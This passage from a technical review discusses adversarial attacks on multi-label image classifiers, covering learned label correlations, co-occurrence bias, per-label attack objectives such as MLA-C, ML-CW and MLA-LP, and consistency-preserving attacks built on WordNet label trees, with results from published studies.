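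The certified radius is also small. On a 448-by-448 colour image, an ∞-norm attack with ε = 0.01 can have a 2-norm about 15 times the certified radius R = 0.5, so the certificate does not determine whether such attacks succeed.

Collective certificates bound how many of a multi-output model's predictions a single perturbation can change. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) does this for graph neural networks, and *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) combines guarantees for individual predictions into one for the whole set. The combined guarantee is stronger because the attacker must choose one perturbation for all outputs, and the worst perturbation for one output may not be the worst for another.

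*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) applies this idea to multi-label image classification, but against a different attacker, who can arbitrarily change the pixels inside one small patch, for example by putting a printed sticker in the scene. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no classifier and applies an existing single-label defence, which masks parts of the image and checks whether the answer changes. It then records the patch positions at which each label is vulnerable. If "dog" and "bicycle" are at risk only from a patch in the bottom left corner and "person" only from one near the top, no single patch can remove all three. The certificate is based on the position with the most labels at risk.

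On MS-COCO, with a patch covering about 2% of the image, certifying each label separately guaranteed an average precision of 41.8%. Accounting for the patch's position raised this to 44.9%. The defended model's average precision on clean images was 85.3%, compared with 91.1% for the undefended model. The gain from accounting for position depends on labels being vulnerable to patches in different places. When several labels depend on the same region of the image, one patch can put them all at risk, much as one perturbation can when their gradients are aligned.

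## Measurements of the correlations that trained classifiers have learned

The scores of two labels can move together under attack even if the labels have separate output weights, sigmoids and loss terms, because the network computes both scores from the same features. Suppose a classifier's score for "fork" is the sum of a tine feature and a table-setting feature, and its score for "knife" is the sum of a blade feature and the same table-setting feature. If the pixel gradients of the three features have length one and are at right angles, the gradients of the two scores have a cosine of 0.5. When the shortest perturbation lowers the "fork" score by a given amount, half of the decrease comes from the table-setting feature, so the "knife" score falls half as far.

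Labels can even be correlated when they use different features. Write the score as f_c(x) = w_c · h(x), where h(x) lists the features and w_c the output weights of label c. If each row of the matrix J is the pixel gradient of one feature, then g_c = Jᵀw_c and

g_a · g_b = w_aᵀ J Jᵀ w_b.

If "fork" used only one feature and "knife" only another, their weight vectors would be perpendicular. But if both features responded to the same pixels, the label gradients would still be aligned. Comparing only the output weights therefore misses part of the learned correlation.

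Even 80 separate networks, one per label, could have aligned gradients. If forks and knives both tend to lie on set tables, the fork and knife networks could both learn to use the table as evidence.

### Extracting a correlation matrix

The main measurements are those of van Thiel, from Delft University of Technology. The study dates from August 2022 or later, judging by the access dates in its references. Its procedure attacks one label at a time:

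1. Record the confidences of all labels on a clean image.
2. Attack the image with one label as the only target.
3. Record all the confidences again and subtract the clean values.
4. Average the differences over 100 images. The result is one row of the matrix, with a column for every label that might have moved.

Repeating this for each label gives an 80-by-80 matrix for MS-COCO. Van Thiel makes one matrix by pushing labels towards "present" and another by pushing them towards "absent". The budget differs between classifiers because it has to bring the attacked label's average confidence close to its target. It was 0.001 for ASL on MS-COCO, 0.005 for ASL on NUS-WIDE and for Query2Label on MS-COCO, and 0.008 for Query2Label on NUS-WIDE. With the step size from van Thiel's main experiments, each of the two Query2Label matrices for MS-COCO takes about 100,000 forward and backward passes.

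The resulting matrix for Query2Label looks like a heatmap of MS-COCO's co-occurrence counts. Labels that often occur together in the training images tend to gain confidence together under attack. The matrix looks much the same when van Thiel computes it on images from a different dataset, so the pattern probably comes from the classifier rather than from which objects appear together in the 100 test images. An attacker could therefore extract the correlations without the training data.

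On MS-COCO, the correlations were much stronger in Query2Label than in ASL. Query2Label lets its label queries exchange information, which could explain the difference, but the two classifiers also have different backbones, and the Query2Label matrix used five times the perturbation budget, so the cause is unclear. On NUS-WIDE, both classifiers had hardly any correlations, which van Thiel attributes to how few of that dataset's labels occur together.

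The flip-up and flip-down matrices are roughly negatives of each other, as expected if scores are linear, since reversing a small perturbation then reverses every change in score. Van Thiel therefore halves the work by computing only the flip-up matrix and changing its signs. But this symmetry can hold only for the pattern of changes, not their sizes, because an absent label with a confidence of 0.02 can rise by 0.1 but can't fall by more than 0.02.

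For the same reason, the matrix hardly shows negative correlations between absent labels. For example, "toaster" and "giraffe" never occur together in the MS-COCO training images. Even if switching on "toaster" greatly lowered the score for "giraffe", the confidence for "giraffe" would barely change.

Van Thiel compared the heatmaps by eye and gives no figure for their similarity. This is a weakness because label frequency alone could make them look alike. A very common label such as "person" co-occurs often with almost every other label, so it has a bright row and column in the co-occurrence heatmap. It could also have a bright column in the learned matrix if its confidence starts higher. A score increase of 1 raises a confidence of 0.02 to only 0.05, but raises a confidence of 0.30 to 0.54. Even if every pair of labels had equally aligned gradients, the labels with higher starting confidences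 would appear more strongly correlated.

A fairer comparison would record changes in scores and correct the co-occurrence counts for frequency. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, make the second correction with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / (−log p(i, j)),

where p(i) is the share of images with label i and p(i, j) the share with both. It is 0 for independent labels, 1 for labels that only ever occur together and −1 for labels that never do. If one label is in 50% of images, another in 10% and both in 5%, their NPMI is 0 despite the high count. Two labels that are each in 1% of images and occur together in 0.5% have a tenth of that count but an NPMI of 0.74.

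### How easily single labels flip

Van Thiel also measured each label's attackability, which is the share of 100 images on which an attack with a fixed budget flips the label. The table gives Pearson correlation coefficients across labels. "Confidence" is the label's confidence before the attack, and "frequency" is how often the label occurs in the training data. Asterisks mark coefficients that are not significant at the 5% level.

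| Classifier and dataset | Absent to present: attackability and confidence | Absent labels: frequency and confidence | Present to absent: attackability and confidence | Present labels: frequency and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL, MS-COCO | 0.76 | 0.64 | −0.47 | 0.10* |
| ASL, NUS-WIDE | −0.05* | 0.57 | −0.31 | 0.08* |
| Query2Label, MS-COCO | 0.72 | 0.53 | −0.54 | −0.06* |
| Query2Label, NUS-WIDE | 0.73 | 0.72 | −0.22 | 0.17* |

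In three of the four cases, an absent label is easier to switch on when its confidence is already relatively high, which is expected because it starts closer to the threshold. A coefficient of 0.76 means that confidence accounts for about 58% of the variance in attackability between labels. Differences in starting confidence therefore matter a good deal compared with differences in how steeply the scores respond to the pixels.

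Present labels are harder to switch off when their confidence is high, but the relationship is weaker, with a correlation of −0.22, so confidence accounts for only 5% of the variance in attackability. Van Thiel notes that both classifiers give nearly all present labels very high confidence, probably because both training losses emphasise present labels. Confidence therefore varies little among present labels and can explain little of the difference in their attackability.

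ASL on NUS-WIDE is the exception for absent labels. Van Thiel attributes this to the classifier giving absent labels such low confidences that the differences between them are too small to matter. These differences might matter more when expressed as scores. Confidences of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by less than 0.01, but their scores are −4.6 and −6.9, so the second label is 1.5 times as far from the threshold as the first. A coefficient calculated from scores would better test whether distance predicts attackability.

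Van Thiel considers the link between frequency and confidence an undesirable bias, because an ideal classifier would use only what is in the image. That seems too strict, because a well-calibrated classifier should give a common object a higher probability than a rare one when the picture is ambiguous. An attacker benefits either way, since common labels start closer to the threshold.

The figures on single labels therefore describe a second way in which dataset statistics affect attacks, which requires no correlation between labels. Common labels could flip together because each is easy to switch on, so counting joint flips is not enough to measure learned correlation. Van Thiel's matrix is better because it is measured by attacking only one label at a time, although starting confidence still distorts it.

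### Does co-occurrence cause the correlation?

Even a precise match between a learned correlation matrix and label co-occurrence would not prove that co-occurrence caused the learned correlations. Forks and knives often appear together, but they also look alike, since both are thin, shiny and made of metal. A network might use the same features for both because of this resemblance, even if no training image contained both. Testing whether co-occurrence is the cause requires changing which objects appear together during training without changing the objects themselves.

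Gairola and colleagues did something similar with a different measure. For each MS-COCO label, they compare a classifier's performance on images where the object appears with typical partners, from the top fifth by NPMI, and on images where it appears with atypical partners, from the bottom fifth. The difference, called the typicality gap, shows how much recognition depends on which other objects are present. It measures contextual bias and involves no attack.

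One of their classifiers shows that shared features are enough to produce the bias. They froze DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, and trained only a linear output layer on MS-COCO. If each label has its own loss term, fitting such a layer amounts to solving 80 separate problems with the same inputs. The classifier's F1 was 71.8% with typical partners and 63.2% with atypical ones, a gap of 8.6 points.

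Ordinary photographs with unusual combinations of objects might also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as smaller objects. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated 5,523 synthetic scenes with controlled combinations. They trained the whole DINOv3 network on MS-COCO and tested it on these scenes. As the number of partner objects rose from zero to four, F1 fell from 91.3% to 88.6% when the partners were typical and from 92.0% to 48.0% when they were atypical.

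In an earlier version of the benchmark, the classifier's recall dropped from 98.0% on scenes without partner objects to 67.0% on scenes where the main object appeared with partners that never accompany it in MS-COCO. Poor image quality doesn't explain the drop, because people who listed what they saw in the same scenes named the main object in 98.3% of the first group and 97.3% of the second.

The evidence on cause comes from training the same network on differently altered images.

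| Change to the training images | Gap on MS-COCO photographs (points) | Gap on synthetic scenes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard flips, crops and resizing | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| Altered colours | 4.6 | 22.5 |
| Generated objects, without pasting from other images (InstAug) | 5.2 | 21.8 |
| Pasted objects from other photographs (SCP) | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Pasted real and generated objects (XPaste) | 4.1 | −0.7 |
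| XPaste plus a preference for atypical partners (AAS) | 3.9 | −0.8 |

Altering colours or generating objects within the same image barely changed the gap on the synthetic scenes, but pasting objects into other images nearly closed it. Pasting creates combinations that are rare in the original photographs, so the result suggests that co-occurrence in the training data causes much of the dependence on context.

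Gairola and colleagues credit their method, AAS, with a reduction of 23.0 points on these scenes, but XPaste, on which AAS builds, already achieves a reduction of 22.9 points. These figures are hard to reconcile with their argument that ordinary pasting preserves natural co-occurrences. A randomly chosen object will often be pasted beside something it rarely appears with, and that seems to be enough to produce nearly all of the reduction.

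The effect on real photographs was much smaller. Every pasting method left at least two thirds of the 5.5-point gap, so either pasting removes only part of the bias or one set of photographs is harder for other reasons. Pasted objects also have unnatural positions and backgrounds, which could make a network rely more on the objects themselves, regardless of which other objects appear with them.

Another result suggests that the bias reflects the training data. Gairola and colleagues trained the classifier on MS-COCO and tested it on photographs from another dataset, Objects365. For most training variants, the gap was between 7.1 and 8.0 points when they ranked partners by co-occurrence in Objects365, and between 12.6 and 14.2 points when they ranked them by co-occurrence in MS-COCO. This fits van Thiel's finding that the learned correlations persist on images from other sources. However,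 the pattern isn't general, because the Objects365 ranking gave the larger gap for two object detectors.

None of these measurements show what happens under an adversarial perturbation. Running van Thiel's extraction on networks trained with and without pasting would show whether breaking up co-occurrence also reduces the correlation the networks learn.

### Vision-language models

Models trained on pictures and text can tag an image by comparing it with a phrase for each label. Gairola and colleagues tested two such models, CLIP and OpenCLIP, on MS-COCO without further training. With atypical partners, mean average precision was 9.5 points lower for CLIP and 11.0 points lower for OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on about 2 billion image-text pairs instead of 400 million. More data evidently doesn't remove the bias, though comparing two models with different training collections can't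 establish that it makes the bias worse. LLaVA-OneVision, which generates text answers about an image, had smaller gaps on the synthetic scenes, and the gaps didn't grow as the number of partners increased.

These experiments measure how well a model recognises objects in unusual combinations. Contextual bias can also make a model report objects that are absent. In *Correlative and Discriminative Label Grouping for Multi-Label Visual Prompt Tuning* (2025), a classifier adapted from a pretrained network still predicted "sink" alongside "toilet" after the researchers removed the sink from a bathroom picture. The example comes from label pairs chosen for their high co-occurrence, so it shows that the error happens but not how often.

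*ReactBench* (2026) studies the same error in vision-language models by deleting objects from images. A language model then sorts the resulting false answers by the association that supposedly produced them, such as from a bicycle to its seat or from a scene to its usual objects. The categories are useful for describing the errors but can't confirm their cause, because the language model's instructions already state that co-occurrence caused them.

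Some of the co-occurrence bias in vision-language models may not be visual. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced the images with noise and found that models still averaged over 95% on ordinary questions. Their accuracy was much lower on questions about counterintuitive images. The models could evidently answer an ordinary question from its wording and from which things usually occur together. An answer that doesn't depend on the image can't change when the image is perturbed, so this kind of co-occurrence bias need not produce learned correlation in van Thiel's sense. A test for learned correlation in these models would have to perturb images and record the answers for several labels, as van Thiel does for classifiers.

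### Chest X-rays before and after an attack

In medical images, correlations between labels can carry real information. *MEDebiaser* (2025) notes that labels may occur together because some conditions cause complications. A classifier that uses one finding as evidence for another is not necessarily wrong, but its outputs for those findings may still change together under attack.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how often CheXNet, a network that detects 14 chest conditions, predicted two labels for the same X-ray. They used the 22,433 test images of the ChestX-ray14 dataset and attacked each with four steps of PGD at ε = 4/255. Their diagrams include only label pairs that occur more than 3,000 times. Under attack, the total for "infiltration" rose from 38,000 to 210,000, and Xu and colleagues conclude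 that the labels became more closely correlated.

The totals exceed the number of images because they count "infiltration" once for every label that accompanies it. They average about 1.7 accompanying labels per image before the attack and 9.4 after it, so the attacked classifier was reporting most of the 14 conditions at once.

This need not involve learned correlation. Most conditions are absent from a typical X-ray, so an attack that makes the classifier's answers wrong will mostly switch labels on, and labels that are on more often will coincide more often. Two independent labels each present in 10% of images coincide in 1% of them. If an attack raises both to 80% and they remain independent, they coincide in 64%. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the attack pushes the classifier towards irrelevant labels. They did not correct their counts for label frequency, so they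 can't separate this effect from a change in how the labels depend on each other.

They also report a targeted attack on a single X-ray with three correct labels. The attack reduced CheXNet's confidence in "effusion" from 95% to 0.02%, in "cardiomegaly" from 97% to 0.5% and in "atelectasis" from 73% to 2.3%, and raised its confidence in "hernia" to 92% and in "mass" to 98%. On that image at least, any correlations CheXNet had learned did not stop the attacker from lowering its confidence in some labels while raising it in others.

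## Experiments with attacks that treat each label separately

The first attacks on multi-label classifiers adapted existing attacks on single-label ones. A single-label attack can work with one loss, because lowering one class's output raises the others. The multi-label versions add up one loss per label and follow the gradient of the sum.

### Adding up the losses

Write L(x, S) for the binary cross-entropy summed over the labels in a set S. MLA-U increases this loss on the target set Ω and ignores all other labels:

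maximise L(x + e, Ω) subject to ‖e‖_p ≤ ε.

MLA-C also tries to keep the loss low on Ω̄, the set of all labels outside Ω:

maximise L(x + e, Ω) − L(x + e, Ω̄) subject to ‖e‖_p ≤ ε.

Mahmood and Elhamifar use MLA-U and MLA-C as baselines and credit them to Song and colleagues, whose multi-label version of FGSM is similar. It takes one step to lower the loss for a set of target answers, which are the opposite of the current answers for labels in set A and the same as the current answers for labels in set B. The attack resembles MLA-U when B is empty and MLA-C when B contains every remaining label.

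MLA-C's objective does not account for relations between labels because each term depends on a single label's score. Suppose an attack has switched off "bicycle" and a held label still has a score of 3. The objective has the same value whether that label is "wheeled vehicle", which should now be absent, or "person", which has no such link to "bicycle".

The gradient is different. The direction in which MLA-C moves the image is based on

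Σ_(c in Ω) (p_c − y_c) · g_c − Σ_(b not in Ω) (p_b − y_b) · g_b,

and every g in this sum comes from backpropagation through the same shared features. A step against "bicycle" therefore also moves the scores of labels that rely on the same evidence. MLA-U, which uses only the first sum, doesn't correct for this.

MLA-C corrects for it, but inefficiently. Suppose two present labels both have a probability of 0.9, and their score gradients have length one and a cosine of 0.8. An MLA-U step against the first label moves the image along −g_1, while an MLA-C step that also holds the second moves it along g_2 − g_1. At the same Euclidean length, the MLA-C step lowers the first score only 0.32 times as much. It also raises the second score by that amount, although the second label was already present and only had to stay present. The conflict eases as the target's probability drops, because the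 weights p_c − y_c then shift towards the target. But with thousands of held labels, many small weights can add up to a large opposing gradient.

On OpenImages, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) found that the gradients of MLA-C's two terms mostly pointed in opposite directions. They hypothesize that the network has learned strong spurious correlations between labels. This is plausible, but the gradients must be opposed wherever an attack can't improve one term without worsening the other, whatever the network has learned. Some of the measured opposition could therefore come from attacks that had nearly converged.

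### Two failures on one photograph

Mahmood and Elhamifar illustrate the problem with a photograph that the classifier labels "person", "organism", "bicycle", "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle". An attack aimed only at "bicycle" succeeds, but the other labels depend on the budget:

- Below ε = 0.125, "person" stays present, but so do "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle", with no bicycle to account for them.
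- Between 0.125 and 0.2, the attack also switches off "person", while the two vehicle labels remain.
- Only from 0.2 can the two vehicle labels switch off, and by then "person" has gone.

An attacker would want to remove the bicycle and both vehicle labels and keep the person, but none of these budgets gives that result. If the budgets use the same 0-to-1 pixel scale as the main experiments, they are more than ten times the usual 0.01, so the example illustrates the problem but is weaker evidence of how an attack behaves at a typical budget.

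The loss of "person" is a non-target flip caused by learned correlation. MLA-C is designed to prevent this flip, but it causes the other failure, inconsistent labels, because its objective is to remove "bicycle" while keeping "wheeled vehicle". A more successful attack therefore makes the inconsistency more certain. MLA-C may also need a larger perturbation if the bicycle is the only vehicle in the picture, because the same pixels should then support both labels, and labels with closely aligned gradients can be hard to separate.

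Predicting "wheeled vehicle" without "bicycle" is a contradiction only if the defender assumes that the label list covers every kind of wheeled vehicle the classifier can report. Otherwise, the object could be a cart. But if an attack turns off "vehicle" and keeps "car" on, the predictions contradict each other whatever other labels are on the list.

Learned correlations between labels sometimes reduce the inconsistency that an attack causes. When Mahmood and Elhamifar attacked "boat" in another image, MLA-U also switched off the broader label "craft" but left "vehicle" on, while MLA-C switched off only "boat". In their tests on Pascal VOC and NUS-WIDE, MLA-U left consistent predictions more often than MLA-C. They attribute this to the positive correlations that networks learn between related labels. MLA-U benefits only when the learned correlations happen to match the semantic relations.

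### Searching for the smallest perturbation

The four attacks that Song and colleagues designed themselves minimise the perturbation instead of fixing a budget. Let t_c be +1 if the attacker wants label c to be present afterwards and −1 if not. Their ML-CW attack, adapted from the single-label attack of Carlini and Wagner, minimises

‖e‖ + λ · Σ_(c in A or B) max(0, t_c · (0.5 − p_c(x + e))).

Each term in the sum is zero when its label is on the wanted side of the threshold. A held label therefore doesn't affect the attack until it flips, whereas MLA-C keeps pushing the classifier to be more confident about it. The weight λ sets how much getting the wanted labels counts relative to keeping the perturbation small. Song and colleagues tried ten values of λ per image, with up to 1,000 optimisation steps for each, and kept the perturbation that satisfied the most label constraints.

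ML-DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation and takes the shortest step that solves the resulting equations. If the columns of P are the signed gradients of the labels in A and B, and q lists the required changes, the step is

Δe = P (PᵀP)⁻¹ q.

The matrix PᵀP contains the inner products between the labels' gradients, so the equation explicitly includes the alignment between labels. This alignment is only geometric, because the equation does not specify which labels should change together. The method then recomputes the gradients and repeats, but it is not guaranteed to converge.

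Song and colleagues' constraints are inequalities, since a held label only has to stay on its side of the threshold, but the formula solves them as equations. As printed, it moves every held label exactly to its threshold. Song and colleagues don't discuss this problem. Linearising probabilities rather than scores adds another error. A label at p = 0.98 has a score of 3.9, but the sigmoid's slope there is so small that the linear estimate of the fall needed to reach the threshold is 24.5, about six times too large. Both problems could contribute to the large perturbations that the method produces.

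The two ranking attacks drop the threshold and optimise only the order of the labels. Rank I penalises the perturbation whenever the highest probability among labels that should be absent exceeds the lowest among labels that should be present. Labels in neither A nor B should rank in between. In an example from Song and colleagues, an attacker wants to remove one of two present labels, which have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99. If the label to remove is the one at 0.98, the order is already correct, so the loss is zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged.

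Rank II fixes this by requiring labels that the attack switches off to rank below those already absent, and labels that it switches on to rank above those already present. Both attacks use only the order of the labels' scores, not which labels occur together or what they mean, although Song and colleagues describe them as using the relationships among labels.

### Results on Pascal VOC

In experiments presented at a 2018 conference, Song and colleagues attacked an Inception-V3 network on sets of 1,000 correctly classified images. They flipped either all 20 labels or just one present and one absent label, leaving the other 18 unchanged. The table gives the results for Pascal VOC 2007. Perturbation size is the root mean square change on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. An ∞-norm budget of 0.01 limits it to 2.55.

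| Attack | Size, two targets | Targets flipped | Held labels flipped | Size, 20 targets | Targets flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.9 | 9.6% | 0.6% | 9.8 | 5.8% |
| ML-DeepFool | 11.1 | 28.6% | 0.8% | 19.2 | 8.4% |
| ML-CW | 2.4 | 95.0% | 0.4% | 9.2 | 45.0% |
| Rank I | 3.2 | 81.0% | 4.2% | 3.9 | 15.5% |
| Rank II | 5.2 | 100.0% | 0.6% | 6.3 | 12.4% |

With two target labels per image, ML-CW flips nearly all the targets with the smallest perturbation and changes about 0.07 of the 18 held labels per image. A single gradient step mostly fails. When all 20 labels are targets, the ranking attacks flip few of them because they can reverse the order of the labels without moving many across 0.5. ML-CW flips 45% in that setting, but it flipped 95% of labels on VOC 2012 with the same type of network, so 45% isn't a general limit. Song and colleagues do not explain the difference.

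In another test on VOC 2007, they tried to remove the label "person" from 100 images. Rank I succeeded on only 2% of them, as expected from its loss function, while ML-CW succeeded on 93% and Rank II on all of them. When the task was to add "sheep", Rank II's success rate fell to 85%. Most images have so few present labels that "sheep" could rank first and still have a probability below 0.5.

These results suggest that treating labels separately is adequate, but tests on this dataset were very unlikely to reveal a problem. The 20 labels include no broader terms such as "vehicle", so no attack could leave "vehicle" present without a label for a specific type of vehicle. The network also had little label co-occurrence to learn from.

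Song and colleagues also chose not to attack binary relevance models, arguing that these split into uncorrelated classifiers that ordinary single-label attacks can handle. The classifiers are trained separately, but a perturbation can still affect them together if they rely on the same evidence.

### Linear programming and impossible constraints

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming*, minimise the largest change to any pixel value. Their attack, MLA-LP, lets L_c be the loss of label c measured towards the wanted answer and requires, for every label,

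L_c(x) + ∇L_c(x) · e ≤ L_c at the threshold.

With cross-entropy, the loss at the threshold is 0.69. If the attacker wants to remove a present label with p = 0.9, its loss is 2.30, and the perturbation must lower it by 1.61. If the attacker wants to keep the label, its loss is 0.11 and may rise by 0.58. MLA-LP can therefore weaken the labels the attacker wants to keep, which often allows a smaller perturbation. Once an extra variable replaces the largest pixel change, the objective and constraints are all linear in e, so a standard solver can find the exact minimum of the approximate problem.

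The constraints may also have no solution. If "bicycle" and "wheeled vehicle" had identical score gradients, no perturbation could lower the first score by 2 and the second by at most 1. Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute many of the failures they observed to such conflicts. Exactly parallel gradients should be rare, because an image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values and the classifier has far fewer labels. But nearly parallel gradients can have almost the same effect. At a cosine of 0.999, lowering one score by 1 and the other by at most 0.5 requires a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 11.2, compared with 1 if the second score is free to change. The longer perturbation may be unusable because it exceeds the budget or pushes pixel values out of range.

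Zhou and colleagues reported that MLA-LP had competitive success rates and much smaller perturbations than earlier attacks. Mahmood and Elhamifar later obtained less favourable results. With one target label on Pascal VOC and ε = 0.01, MLA-LP succeeded on 56% of images for ML-GCN, 16% for ASL and 19% for ML-Decoder. The successful attacks flipped only about 0.1% of semantically unrelated labels, but this figure excludes the images on which the attack failed, which probably include those where the constraints conflicted most. MLA-LP also needs a separate gradient for every label at each step, and it did not converge on OpenImages.

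### Showing or hiding every label

Separate losses suit some goals better than others. In *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested nine attacks that tried to make the classifier report as many labels as possible. They set the target to "present" for every label and counted an attack as successful if the classifier reported enough labels, regardless of which ones. The required number rose from 2 to the whole label list, with steps such as 3, 5 and 9 in between.

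They attacked ML-GCN, which has label co-occurrence built in, and ML-LIW, the network of Song and colleagues, whose training loss rewards ranking present labels above absent ones. Most tests used up to 1,000 correctly classified images, with an average of 1.2 to 1.6 present labels per image, depending on the dataset. The table shows the percentage of images on which the strongest attacks switched on every label.

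| Attack | ML-GCN, VOC 2007 | ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | ML-GCN, MS-COCO | ML-LIW, VOC 2007 | ML-LIW, VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 83.2 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 97.3 |
| ML-CW | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 44.8 | 42.2 |

FGSM, its 2-norm variant, ML-DeepFool and MLA-LP never switched on the full list of labels on any model or dataset. But on ML-GCN, an attack with no information about label relations can switch on all 80 MS-COCO labels in nearly every image. Positive alignment between the labels' gradients makes this easier, because nearly all the flips go from absent to present. ML-GCN was also easier to attack than ML-LIW on both VOC datasets. This would be expected if building label co-occurrence into the model increases the alignment, but the two models also have different backbones and training losses, so the comparison can't isolate the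 cause.

ML-LIW also shows that no attack switched on every label in any image from NUS-WIDE or MS-COCO, although ML-CW switched on at least 65 labels in every image. A few labels might have been very far from their thresholds, or switching on some labels might have made others harder to switch on. Liu and colleagues do not report which labels stayed off, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

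The attacks are hard to rank by success rate because their perturbation limits differed. FGSM could change each pixel value by 0.3, or about 76 on a 0–255 scale, and still did badly. PGD took 40 steps of 0.002, which add up to at most 0.08, while MI-FGSM took 40 steps of 0.01, which could add up to 0.4 if nothing else limited them. MI-FGSM may therefore have outperformed PGD because of larger perturbations rather than momentum. Liu and colleagues tested MLA-LP on only 200 images per dataset and do not report how large the final perturbations were.

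The opposite goal is to hide every label. Liu and colleagues trace it to *Hiding All Labels for Multi-label Images* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2021) and say it aims to leave the classifier with no information about the scene. *A comprehensive transplanting of black box adversarial attacks* (2025) adapted single-label attacks that don't need the network's parameters to the multi-label setting. Most of them hid all labels on more than 60% of images for ML-GCN and more than 30% for ML-LIW, but they were not effective at inverting every label. The paper attributes the variation between goals to label correlation. The number of flips is another likely reason, since hiding takes one flip per present label, while inversion takes 20 flips on Pascal VOC and 80 on MS-COCO.

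Hiding labels is still a goal of attacks in medical imaging. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) presents an attack intended to make a classifier miss every disease that is present. X-rays without findings are common, so a defender could not treat an empty prediction as suspicious in itself.

### When separate losses are enough

Ignoring semantic relations does little harm to an attack that aims to make the classifier predict every label or none, since neither result breaks an "is a kind of" relation and there are no other labels to preserve. An attack that stops partway may break such a relation, for example by turning on "car" before "vehicle".

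Separate losses are also adequate for a small set of target labels if they are unrelated in meaning to the other labels and the network has not learned to correlate the two groups. "Person" and "bicycle" have no parent-child relation, but an attack on one can still flip the other if the network has learned that they occur together. "Wheeled vehicle" may have to change with "bicycle" because a bicycle is a wheeled vehicle, even if the network has learned no correlation between the labels.

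In *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues criticize earlier attacks because separate losses may use more perturbation than necessary, even when they lead to the right labels. This criticism applies most clearly when the perturbation budget is too small to flip every target, since the sum of losses doesn't select labels that take little perturbation to flip together.

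### Choosing a target in single-label attacks

Single-label attacks can instead use semantic relations to choose which wrong class to target. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, compared targeting the class most similar in meaning to the true one with targeting the least similar. They ran five attacks on three ImageNet classifiers and measured similarity with WordNet, the language models BERT and TinyLLAMA, and CLIP's text embeddings.

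On average, the attacks reached the most similar class in 46% to 56% of cases, depending on the similarity measure, and the least similar in 39% to 44%. Either way, the label changed in close to 80% of images. Similarity therefore affected which class the classifier predicted more than whether the attack changed its prediction.

This advantage may not apply to multi-label attacks. Removing "bicycle" from the predicted labels does not add "motorcycle", and any alignment between the two labels' gradients makes it harder to remove one while adding the other.

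## Experiments with attacks that keep the predicted labels consistent

An attacker who removes "bicycle" can avoid an obvious contradiction by also removing "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle". GMLA identifies the extra labels that must change and tries to flip them all with one perturbation. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, a preprint by Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), introduced the first version of GMLA and a detector for contradictory predictions. Their 2024 conference paper keeps the search for extra labels, changes how the attack holds the remaining labels fixed, and adds tests on a classifier with thousands of labels.

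### Building the label tree

To build the graphs for Pascal VOC and NUS-WIDE, Mahmood and Elhamifar match each dataset label to the WordNet entry that best fits its description, and add the broader terms above it as new labels. If a label has several broader terms, they keep the one with the highest Wu-Palmer similarity, which is high when the nearest common ancestor of two terms lies deep in the hierarchy. Each label then has at most one parent, so the graph is a tree. Their *Supplementary Material* also describes a pruning step that deletes every node with one parent and only one child.

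For Pascal VOC, this gives two trees, one under "instrumentality" and one under "organism". The labels above "bicycle" are "wheeled vehicle", "vehicle", "conveyance" and "instrumentality", so if a bicycle is the only object in a picture, removing it takes five label flips. Removing a car takes six, because it also has "motor vehicle" above it, and removing a person takes two.

The tree inherits some odd groupings from WordNet. "Bus" and "train" belong to "public transport", which sits beside "vehicle" rather than under it. Predicting "bus" without "vehicle" is therefore consistent under this tree, though most people would call it a contradiction.

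The official OpenImages hierarchy covers only 600 classes, so about 94% of the classifier's 9,600 labels have no recorded relations at all.

### Finding the consistent target set

The search for Ψ starts from each target and moves up and down through the present labels. Going up, it removes a parent unless another of its children is present and accounts for it. Going down, it removes every present child unless the child has another present parent, which never happens in a tree.

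Suppose an attack aims to remove the label "bicycle" from the predictions for an image that is also labeled "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle". Which other labels it must remove to keep the predictions consistent depends on what else is in the image.

| Also in the picture | Labels to remove | Labels that can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related | bicycle, wheeled vehicle, vehicle | – |
| A motorcycle, so "motor vehicle" is present | bicycle | wheeled vehicle, vehicle |
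| A boat, so "craft" is present | bicycle, wheeled vehicle | vehicle |

In the full Pascal VOC tree, the labels "conveyance" and "instrumentality" remain whenever "vehicle" remains. In the first row, they are removed too, unless an object such as a bus or a bottle falls under them.

The extra flips may require little additional perturbation. They all go from present to absent, and in the training data a parent label is present whenever its child is, so the gradients of their scores should be well aligned. If five labels have linear scores, margins of 1 and pairwise cosines of 0.8, flipping all five takes a perturbation of length 1.09, while flipping one and keeping the other four scores unchanged takes one of length 2.01. For labels in the same branch of the tree, the consistent attack may therefore be easier than flipping a single label.

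### Which rules the search applies

Both papers define consistency by two rules. If a parent label is present, at least one of its children must be present. If all of a parent's children are absent, the parent must be absent. These rules are contrapositives, so they are equivalent.

That rule does not cover the papers' own examples. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) argue that an attack that removes "vehicle" must also remove "car", because predicting a car without a vehicle would reveal the attack. But the stated rule allows this prediction, since it is satisfied whenever "vehicle" is absent, whatever its child labels are. The example needs another rule, that a child label can be present only if its parent is present.

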